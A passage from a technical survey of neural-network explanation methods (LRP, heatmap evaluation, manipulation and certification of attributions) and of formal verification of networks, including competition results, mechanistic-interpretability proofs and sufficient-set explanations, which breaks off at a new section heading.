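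On SUN397, the sensitivity maps did worse than a random ranking. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suspect that its gradients were unreliable on pictures from a different collection. The test itself may be unreliable for the same reason, because a photograph with squares of coloured noise is also unlike anything in the training data. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) raise this objection in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. If the network reacts to the noise, the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

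One way to test heatmaps is to remove the pixels they mark as most relevant from every training image, train a new network on the damaged images and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. The damaged images then resemble the ones the network was trained on. But the new network may rely on different features from the original, which is the network the heatmaps were meant to explain. Arras and colleagues reject the test for this reason.

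The results of these tests also depend on what replaces the removed features. In the three-feature network, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 5, but setting it to 2 raises the score by 5. A heatmap that ranks x₁ first therefore looks good if the replacement value is 0 and bad if it is 2. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, from theory and examples, that the ranking of attribution methods in such tests depends heavily on this choice. A result that favors one method over another is weak evidence about the methods unless it holds for several replacements.

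Other measures of faithfulness capture different things. Sarpong and Commey describe "comprehensiveness", the drop in the model's output when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency", the drop when only the top features remain. Some researchers also check whether the attributions sum to the change in output. Any method that satisfies conservation by construction passes this check, so passing it adds nothing to the proof.

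LRP still does well in recent removal tests. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies it to models trained on the gene activity of individual cells and masks genes in order of relevance. LRP was the most faithful method on every architecture tested. However, the researchers used the same kind of test to choose the LRP rules for each architecture, so a user who picks a default rule may get worse results.

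### Questions with a known answer

Arras and colleagues avoided using damaged images by building a benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, in which they knew where the evidence was. It consists of 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each showing 3 to 10 objects (cubes, spheres or cylinders) on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns a single object whose exact outline is known. A good heatmap should concentrate on that object, since the background and the other objects are irrelevant to the answer.

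A trained relation network, which compares pairs of image locations in light of the question, answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly. The heatmaps for its correct answers were then scored on two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of total relevance that lies inside the object's outline. Rank accuracy is the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline, where the number of pixels considered equals the number in the object.

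| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

LRP's lead is large overall but much smaller for objects that cover more than 1,000 pixels, where even the plain gradient reaches 0.82. On the complex questions, which may involve several objects, LRP also ranks first under the strictest definition of the relevant objects, with a mass accuracy of 0.82.

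These are each method's best results, because Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark. They tried different settings and ten ways of combining the red, green and blue relevances of a pixel. The best combinations for mass accuracy square the relevances, which gives extra weight to the strongest pixels. Tuning had a large effect. For example, Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the reference image was black instead of grey. For LRP, the best choice was the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers and the zᴮ rule at the input, whereas LRP-ε in every layer performed very poorly. The LRP results in the table therefore apply to only one combination of rules, and another combination would have scored below several other methods.

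The ranking also contradicts the randomisation tests. Guided Backprop, which had failed those tests, did fairly well here, and Grad-CAM, which had passed them, came near the bottom. Arras and colleagues also doubted that the convergence proved by Sixt and colleagues mattered for the 12-layer network tested here, since the z⁺ rule found the right object so reliably. They suggested it might matter only in much deeper networks.

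Sixt and Landgraf tested this by training their own relation network on the same task, to 93.47 percent accuracy, and computing 1,000 sets of heatmaps with the z⁺ rule. Each set had one heatmap for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same type (such as "cube" instead of "sphere") and one for a different question about the same picture. The relevance moved to other objects when the question changed, but there were no visible differences between the heatmaps for the correct and wrong answers.

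The architecture explains how both results can be true. The relation network takes an 8 × 8 grid of image features, forms all 64 × 64 pairs of locations, and attaches the encoded question to each pair. The question therefore affects the activations in the layers just above the image features, and the z⁺ rule divides relevance according to those activations. The choice between "cube" and "sphere" happens nearer the output, in layers whose influence is lost as the rule propagates relevance back toward the image.

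The heatmaps for "cube" and "sphere" can reasonably be somewhat similar, because the evidence for both answers should lie on the object in question. But a heatmap should also show that the object's shape supports one answer and counts against the other, which the z⁺ rule can't do. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained the final layers to answer "sphere" wherever the old network answered "cube", the heatmap would stay the same. CLEVR-XAI thus provides good evidence that this version of LRP finds the parts of the image the network used, but no evidence that the heatmap explains why the network gave one answer and not another.

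### Finding cues that nobody intended

A heatmap can be useful without being a complete explanation if it leads someone to a fault they can confirm independently. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading the questioner's body language.

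Two classifiers were almost equally good at recognising horses in the PASCAL VOC 2007 image collection. One was a neural network, with an average precision of 81.6 percent. The other, with 80.5 percent, used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in a picture. But their LRP heatmaps were very different. The neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which apparently nobody had noticed in years of using the collection.

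Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. LRP had drawn their attention to the tag. The edits prove that the tag influenced the Fisher vector classifier, and this proof doesn't depend on whether LRP is justified.

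Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) shrinks the heatmaps for a class and groups similar ones into clusters. A small, distinct cluster may indicate an unusual strategy. For horses, separate clusters for upright and wide pictures again showed the Fisher vector classifier relying on the copyright tag, and another cluster showed it relying on the hurdles at riding competitions.

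SpRAy also revealed that the neural network was relying on padding in some aeroplane pictures. In one cluster, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square inputs, so the software had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced smooth blue bands. An earlier visual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed this.

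To check the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise in the strips lowered it most, and sky-blue strips lowered it less than cropping did. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, especially at the top and bottom. These results fit the explanation that the network had learned to associate smooth bands with aeroplanes.

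Both classifiers recognised more horses in pictures with hurdles, but the neural network's heatmaps marked the horses and riders rather than the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude from these heatmaps that the network did not use the hurdles. They did not test this by editing pictures, as they had for the copyright tag. The paper's cases are also successes, so a user can't learn from them how often a suspicious heatmap points to a cue that doesn't affect the classification.

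### The same prediction with a different heatmap

All of these studies assume that nobody has tampered with the picture. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made heatmaps look like a target of their choice by changing pictures so slightly that a person would hardly notice, while keeping the network's output approximately constant. In one example, the heatmap showed the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

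LRP-0 heatmaps, like gradients, can jump at the border between two linear regions. An attacker can exploit this by crossing a border while keeping the score fixed. The two inputs in the table lie on either side of the border where h₂ switches off in the three-feature network. They differ by at most 0.045 in any feature and have exactly the same score.

| Input | Score | LRP-0 | z⁺ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
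| (1.99, 1, 1) | 7.95 | (9.95, 1, −3) | (6.35, 1.60, 0) |
| (2.01, 0.955, 1) | 7.95 | (8.04, 1.91, −2) | (6.42, 1.53, 0) |

The LRP-0 relevance of x₂ almost doubles, even though x₂ gets smaller. The relevances under the z⁺ rule barely change at this border, but one border in a tiny network doesn't show that the rule would withstand an attack in a large one.

In real networks, the attacker has far more ways to change the image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Within one linear region, keeping all 1,000 class scores of an ImageNet classifier fixed imposes only 1,000 conditions on changes to those numbers. The attacker can therefore search more than 149,000 independent directions for a border that alters the heatmap in the desired way.

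The general quantity behind this is curvature, meaning how fast the slopes change as the input moves. If the curvature is at most H everywhere along the way, then moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most H × d. At a border of a ReLU network, no finite H exists. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proved a bound of this type for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU:

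softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(ρz)) / ρ

The parameter ρ controls how sharply softplus bends. When z rises from −0.05 to 0.05, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. With ρ = 10, the slope of softplus rises only from 0.38 to 0.62.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus with two changes to training: weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and a penalty on curvature. All three made gradient heatmaps more stable against random noise in the input. Random noise is an easier test than an attack, because an attacker searches for the worst possible change. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains the network to widen the gaps between the importance scores of different features, rather than to reduce curvature, so that a small change to the input is less likely to alter their order.

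These remedies have drawbacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that replacing the activation functions can make the network less accurate and that explicit penalties are hard to apply to large models. It aims to get the same stability from ordinary training. A more basic problem is that training a smoother network gives more stable heatmaps of a different network. If the original network's slopes do change abruptly, a heatmap that changes with them describes that network correctly.

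### Certifying that a pixel stays important

Being hard to manipulate in experiments is not the same as being impossible to manipulate, so some researchers prove limits on how far an explanation can move. Most earlier certificates give one number per image, such as the smallest possible overlap between the most important pixels before and after a change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

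1. Make 100 copies of the picture and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.15.
2. Compute a heatmap for every copy and label the top K percent of its pixels "important" and the others "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel's label if the samples show, with 99.9 percent confidence, that it would occur in more than 75 percent of all noisy copies. Otherwise, leave the pixel undecided.

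The proof uses the fact that moving the picture slightly can't change these percentages by much, because the clouds of noisy copies around the old and new pictures largely overlap. Suppose a label has probability p around the original picture, and an attacker changes the picture by a distance d, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The label's probability around the new picture is then at least

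Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.674. The probability therefore stays above one half as long as d is less than 0.674 × 0.15, or about 0.10, and the label remains the more common one.

The certificate covers every possible change within that distance, including those an attacker would choose, but the distance is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, a distance of 0.10 allows an attacker to change about 650 of the 150,528 numbers by one step each. Raising the threshold above 75 percent would extend the distance, but at 95 percent Anani and colleagues could certify almost nothing with 100 copies.

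The certificate also applies to the smoothed map of labels, not to the heatmap that LRP produces for the original picture. And a stable label can be wrong. A method that always returned the same heatmap would get a certificate for every pixel. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient and Guided Backprop maps at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, they got nearly the same grid pattern regardless of the noise. Almost every pixel received a certificate, but the maps located the object no better than chance.

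For this reason, they also tested whether the certified pixels were the right ones. They compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. In one test, they joined four pictures of different classes into a grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important lay in the picture of the class being explained. In another, they removed the certified pixels and measured how much the network's confidence fell.

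LRP and RISE had the best overall balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of a picture and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting scores. At the level of input pixels, RISE had the most certified pixels and LRP came second, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients had almost none. When only the top 10 percent of pixels counted as important, LRP, RISE and occlusion put almost all of those pixels in the right picture of the grid, compared with about a quarter expected from a heatmap that ignored the class. On ResNet-18, removing the pixels certified for LRP or RISE caused the steepest initial fall in confidence.

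To certify one picture, RISE needed 600,000 runs of the network, at 6,000 masks per heatmap, whereas LRP needed 100 forward and 100 backward passes. LRP was again a composite, with LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers and the zᴮ rule at the input. Anani and colleagues did not run LRP on the one transformer they tested, although AttnLRP had been available for a year, so LRP's good results in the study apply only to convolutional networks.

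## What formal verification proves about a network

Formal verification proves limits on a network's output, whereas the pixel certificates of Anani and colleagues limit how far a heatmap can change when the picture changes. Each specification has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that a network classifies as a car. The precondition covers all rotations of the photograph by up to a chosen number of degrees, and the postcondition requires the classification to remain "car". A verifier then looks for either a proof or a counterexample, here a rotation that changes the classification.

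Take the three-feature network used earlier, y = 2h₁ − h₂ with h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + x₃). Suppose that its features can range from 0 to 4, and consider two claims:

- Claim A: if x₁ = x₃ = 1, then y is positive for every x₂.
- Claim B: if x₁ = x₂ = 1, then y is positive for every x₃.

Testing can't prove either claim, because each covers infinitely many inputs. It can also miss a violation. Claim B is false, but the scores at x₃ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5, which all satisfy it.

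### Searching for a violation

A constraint solver searches for an input that breaks the claim. For Claim A, this means an x₂ between 0 and 4 with y ≤ 0. The network becomes a list of equations in which each ReLU allows two cases: either its total is at least zero and the neuron outputs that total, or the total is negative and the neuron outputs zero. With x₁ = x₃ = 1, the totals are 1 + x₂ for h₁ and x₂ for h₂. Neither can be negative, so only one case remains:

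y = 2(1 + x₂) − x₂ = 2 + x₂

A violation would require x₂ ≤ −2, which is outside the range. The search has covered every case, and this proves Claim A.

For Claim B, the total of h₂ is x₃, which is never negative, but the total of h₁ is 3 − x₃, which can have either sign. When h₁ is active, x₃ is at most 3 and y = 6 − 3x₃. The solver can return the counterexample x₃ = 3, where y = −3, and anyone can check it by running the network.

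*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes several kinds of solver that work this way. SMT solvers combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic, while mixed-integer programming represents each neuron's on or off state by a variable that must be 0 or 1. Both are complete in the verifier's sense but become slow on large networks.

### Bounding the output

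A faster approach, called interval arithmetic, calculates a range for each neuron and passes the ranges forward. For Claim A, h₁ lies between 1 and 5, and h₂ between 0 and 4, so the score is at least 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 and at most 2 × 5 − 0 = 10. The method is sound because the true scores, which run from 2 to 6, always lie inside the calculated range. But a lower bound of −2 doesn't prove that y is positive.

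The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, at x₂ = 0, with the highest h₂, at x₂ = 4, and no single input produces both. For Claim B, interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −4. The lower bound is negative for both the true claim and the false one, so interval arithmetic cannot settle either claim.

Abstract interpretation is the general name for calculating with sets that are guaranteed to contain every possible value. Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such techniques "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but adds that they work well in practice.

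Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For Claim A, they record h₁ as 1 + x₂ and h₂ as x₂, so the shared x₂ partly cancels and the result is again 2 + x₂. If a neuron can switch on or off within the range, the method encloses its output between two straight lines. The lower line can be αz, where z is the neuron's total and α is any number from 0 to 1. In Claim B, this gives

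y ≥ 2α(3 − x₃) − x₃

With α = 1, the lowest value on the right is −6. With α = 0 it is −4, which is the true minimum. A proof that y never falls below −5 would therefore succeed with α = 0 but fail with α = 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, adjusts such slopes automatically to get the tightest bound it can.

### Splitting the problem

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller ones and bound each separately. This is called branch and bound. It lets interval arithmetic prove Claim A after all:

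| Range of x₂ | Lowest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Verification succeeds on the first try for the range from 2 to 4. It narrowly fails for the range from 0 to 2 but succeeds for each half, so three pieces cover the whole range from 0 to 4.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few of them. A photograph has too many, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on neurons, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and a standard algorithm can quickly check whether the property holds. But with 50 undecided neurons there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion, although good bounds can eliminate most of them together.

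No known method avoids this growth for all networks. Singh and colleagues note that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result they attribute to Katz and several co-authors. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is the search for a counterexample. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

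The proof that verifying ReLU networks is hard translates 3-SAT problems into networks. In 3-SAT, the task is to make every clause in a formula, such as "a or b or c", true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, 1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. If a variable a is negated, 1 − a takes its place. Two more neurons per variable can compute a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only if a is 0 or 1, so the network can exclude values in between. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

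This is a worst-case result. In the 2026 competition, four tools gave correct answers for all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) notes that verification is undecidable for transformers in general, so no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs.

### What current verifiers can settle

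*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track. α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 with no penalties for wrong answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

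The table has some of α,β-CROWN's results.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filters for chatbot messages | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

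The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each and advise pilots when to turn. When researchers first verified them, some questions took days to answer, and the runs for others never finished. A verification competition now allows 116 seconds per question, and three tools answered all 186 questions.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only one pixel vary, which leaves most neurons in a fixed state. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain softmax and products of variables, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. Their designers simplified them by replacing layer normalisation, but removed the questions that basic methods could answer. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that the networks in such competitions don't reflect the complexity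 of the models people use.

Training can make a network easier to verify but somewhat less accurate. One classifier of small colour pictures, trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, was 57 percent accurate on unaltered pictures. For 35 percent of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and stayed correct under any such change. Stability alone would be easy to achieve because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a network that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust.

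A proof about a network's outputs also holds for any equivalent network, even if its layers compute those outputs differently. A z⁺ heatmap can differ between equivalent networks, and so can the time needed to find the proof. To make harder test questions, a program called Relusplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one in which more neurons can switch on or off within the input range. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 questions in the benchmark that used this method.

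The vision transformers also show how hard it is to judge an answer of "proved" on its own. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, far more than any rival, and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. Elsewhere in the competition, it received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The benchmark's designers had deliberately left out most questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier. The score therefore isn't good evidence that ACT's 77 extra proofs are valid, though they may be.

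A subtler problem is that many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but networks run on rounded ones. The organisers check all counterexamples in one fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that the verdict can depend on numerical details when an output is extremely close to the limit.

### Proof assistants and the missing specification

A solver automatically answers a narrow class of questions, whereas a proof assistant such as Lean can check proofs of almost any mathematical statement but needs a person or another program to supply them. Lean therefore suits theorems about all networks of a given kind, such as the conservation of relevance, while a verifier usually examines particular networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, comes with Lean versions of its formal arguments.

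The two kinds of program can also work together, as they do in TorchLean. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is for every "proved" result to come with a proof that others can check.

AI systems now commonly write Lean proofs in mathematics, so proving things is less of an obstacle than it was. However, Lean cannot tell whether a specification expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone formalising Claim B accidentally requires x₃ to be both above 4 and below 0. No number meets both conditions, so "y is positive for every such x₃" is true, and an AI system could prove it in a line or two. Lean would accept the proof, although Claim B is false.

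To verify a neural network, somebody first has to turn an everyday requirement into conditions on numbers. The chatbot filters in the table are meant to recognise a message even after someone rewords it. Their designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to convert each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The 418 proofs establish that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in those boxes. No proof about the filter can show whether the next user's rewording will fall inside a box, because that depends on the language model and on how people reword things.

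In another benchmark, a generative network produces images of slanted handwritten digits, and the verifier analyzes this network and the digit classifier as one system. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 properties and refuted the other 8. The proofs cover only the images the generator produces, which may differ from real slanted handwriting.

Global properties, which don't refer to particular test inputs, would give stronger guarantees. Singh and colleagues explain that they are hard to state for images and text, because a single pixel or number has no clear meaning. Dolcetti and colleagues see the same difficulty with generative models, whose output has no single correct label. They suggest that machine learning could propose properties for formal tools to check. Someone would still have to decide whether a proposed property is the one that matters.

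### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most verifiers use a network's weights without any account of what the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use such an account in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They drew on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a trained network carries out. If the recovered algorithm is right, it should be possible to prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input.

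"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run them all and compare the results with the proofs. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number.

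Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. The second is the result of running that calculation on one network, which is a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
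|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 0.702 | 2²¹ |

The middle proof relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For the input (7, 20, 50, 31), it checks simpler inputs such as (7, 7, 50, 31) and (20, 20, 50, 31), which keep the largest number and the last one. If the network is right on all these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. This makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

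The shortest of the three proofs simplifies the network further and assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. This means the guarantee can be used to test the explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test for mechanistic explanations from any source. Among the 151 networks, those that matched the simplified description more closely generally got better guarantees from proofs of the same length.

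However, a weak guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. Part of the loss comes from minimising two terms separately although they share a variable, which also spoiled interval arithmetic for Claim A. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving most of the shared part into one term before minimising. Without this step, the guarantee of 0.702 would have been 0.349.

Small errors with no known pattern are the more serious problem. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in practice.

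Later work has extended the method to other tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine permutations. Its interpretation gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier interpretations of the same networks, which is a reason to prefer it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the fully connected layers compute their results in networks that do clock arithmetic. Previous researchers had described these layers by listing the result for every input, which compresses nothing.

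In all these cases, people had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this step using a crosscoder, an additional network that learns to rebuild the activations of many layers from a small set of active features. The proof bounds the difference between the real and rebuilt activations, layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

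K is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply a difference in its input. If K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the error bound is 0.1 after the first layer, then 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 after the next three. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the resulting guarantee was informative for a single fully connected layer but not for the whole model.

Part of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, a crosscoder trained to avoid such overlaps retained 63 percent of its full performance, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary one.

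### Proofs about circuits

Other researchers try to prove more limited statements about a network's internal workings. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take an observation about attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most weight, and use bound propagation to certify that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of that input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for the automated discovery of circuits.

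Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses solvers to check four properties of a circuit: it makes the same choices as a simple reference program, irrelevant changes to the text don't alter its choices, every connection in it is needed for at least one input, and small changes to its final internal vector don't alter the choice. Somani first verified all four on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, for circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket.

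The same approach was less successful on a model the size of GPT-2 small. Circuits found by the usual methods were nearly always right on new prompts, but a solver rejects a universal claim over a single exception. For brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads, so it barely simplified the model.

Somani therefore changed the model to make a proof possible. He removed layer normalisation, replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs, and adjusted only the parameters attached to those programs. The resulting circuit for quotation marks has three connections and passed all four checks on 1,280 fixed prompts in 67 seconds. Running the circuit on those prompts would have confirmed that it chooses correctly on them, but the proof also covers every change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final internal vector. The proof applies only to the rebuilt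 circuit on those prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside them.

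## Explanations checked by a verifier

Under Claim A in the previous section, the three-feature network outputs "yes" for every x₂ from 0 to 4, as long as x₁ and x₃ both equal 1. The proof of this claim can also serve as an explanation, since it shows that the values of x₁ and x₃ are enough to determine the output. {x₁, x₃} is a sufficient set, also called an abductive explanation, because if these features keep their values, the prediction stays the same however the other features vary within a stated range.

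The set of all features is always sufficient, because no feature is left to vary. A useful explanation therefore leaves out as many features as possible. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features would break the guarantee.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at its value and goes through the features in some order:

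1. Let the next feature vary over its range, together with all the features freed so far.
2. Ask the verifier whether the prediction is the same for all these inputs.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.

For the input (1, 1, 1), with each feature ranging from 0 to 4, the algorithm does the following:

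- **x₁:** Setting x₁ to 0 gives a score of −2, so the algorithm keeps x₁.
- **x₂:** Claim A is true, so x₂ goes free.
- **x₃:** With x₂ now free as well, the verifier can return x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3, where the score is −3. This is the counterexample that refuted Claim B, and the algorithm keeps x₃.

The result is {x₁, x₃}. Any other order would give the same result, because x₁ and x₃ can each change the answer on their own.

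The algorithm needs only one pass through the features. If freeing a feature allows a counterexample, freeing more features doesn't remove that counterexample, so there is no reason to try the feature again. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) prove in *VERIX* that the final set is sufficient if the verifier is sound, and minimal if the verifier is also complete. When an incomplete verifier can't decide, the algorithm keeps the feature in the set, which may then be larger than necessary but is still sufficient.

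### Comparing the set with the heatmaps

The z⁺ heatmap for the same input is (2, 1, 0). It conserves the score of 3, ranks x₁ and x₂ highest, and assigns x₃ zero relevance. A user who concluded that x₁ and x₂ determine the answer would be relying on Claim B, which is false. In the LRP-0 heatmap, (5, 1, −3), the top two features are x₁ and x₃ when ranked by absolute relevance, and x₁ and x₂ when ranked by signed relevance.

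| Explanation | Result | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule | (2, 1, 0) | How the score of 3 divides when only positive contributions count |
| LRP-0 | (5, 1, −3) | Each feature's value times the slope of the score |
| Sufficient set | {x₁, x₃} | With x₁ = x₃ = 1, the answer is "yes" for every x₂ from 0 to 4 |

The sufficient set includes x₃, even though x₃ lowers the score, because setting it to 3 would change the answer. The set leaves out x₂ because the answer stays "yes" as x₂ goes from 0 to 4, even though the score rises from 2 to 6. A feature outside the set can therefore have a large effect on the score. The set also has no numbers or signs, so a reader can't tell from it that x₁ supported the answer and x₃ opposed it.

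LRP-0 picked the right pair partly by chance, because its relevances depend on local slopes, while the range from 0 to 4 extends well beyond the linear region around the input.

Whether a set of features is sufficient depends only on the function the network computes, which is an advantage over the z⁺ rule. An earlier section compared max(0, x₁) with a network that also adds max(0, x₂) and then subtracts it. At the input (1, 3), the z⁺ rule gave x₂ three quarters of the relevance in the second network. A complete verifier frees x₂ in both networks. Interval arithmetic, however, would keep x₂ in the explanation of the second network because it does not account for the cancellation. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ between 0 and 4, it can only place the output between −3 and 5. With a loose verifier, the explanation can therefore depend on how the network is written.

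### The range changes the answer

Critics often object that sufficient sets depend on a range someone has to choose. The table shows the minimal sets for the example when each feature may move a given distance up or down from 1.

| Allowed distance | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | The empty set |
| 0.4 | {x₁} and {x₃} |
| 0.55 | {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} |
| 0.8 | {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} |

At a distance of 0.3, the score can't fall below 0.3, so the answer is "yes" even if all three features vary. At a distance of 0.8, the two features that the z⁺ rule ranks highest form a sufficient set, but they don't over the range from 0 to 4.

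Wu and colleagues respond to this objection by showing several ranges at once. For a handwritten 0, they colour each pixel by the largest range at which it can be left free to vary. Deep blue pixels can take any value, while bright yellow pixels can't vary by even 5 percent. At 1 percent, the whole picture can vary without changing the prediction. The map shows how the explanation depends on the range, but the user still has to decide which range matters.

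The row for 0.55 also shows that a minimal set isn't always the smallest one. If the deletion algorithm frees x₁ first, it can't free anything else and returns {x₂, x₃}. If it tries x₂ and x₃ first, it frees both and returns {x₁}.

### Attribution scores as a search order

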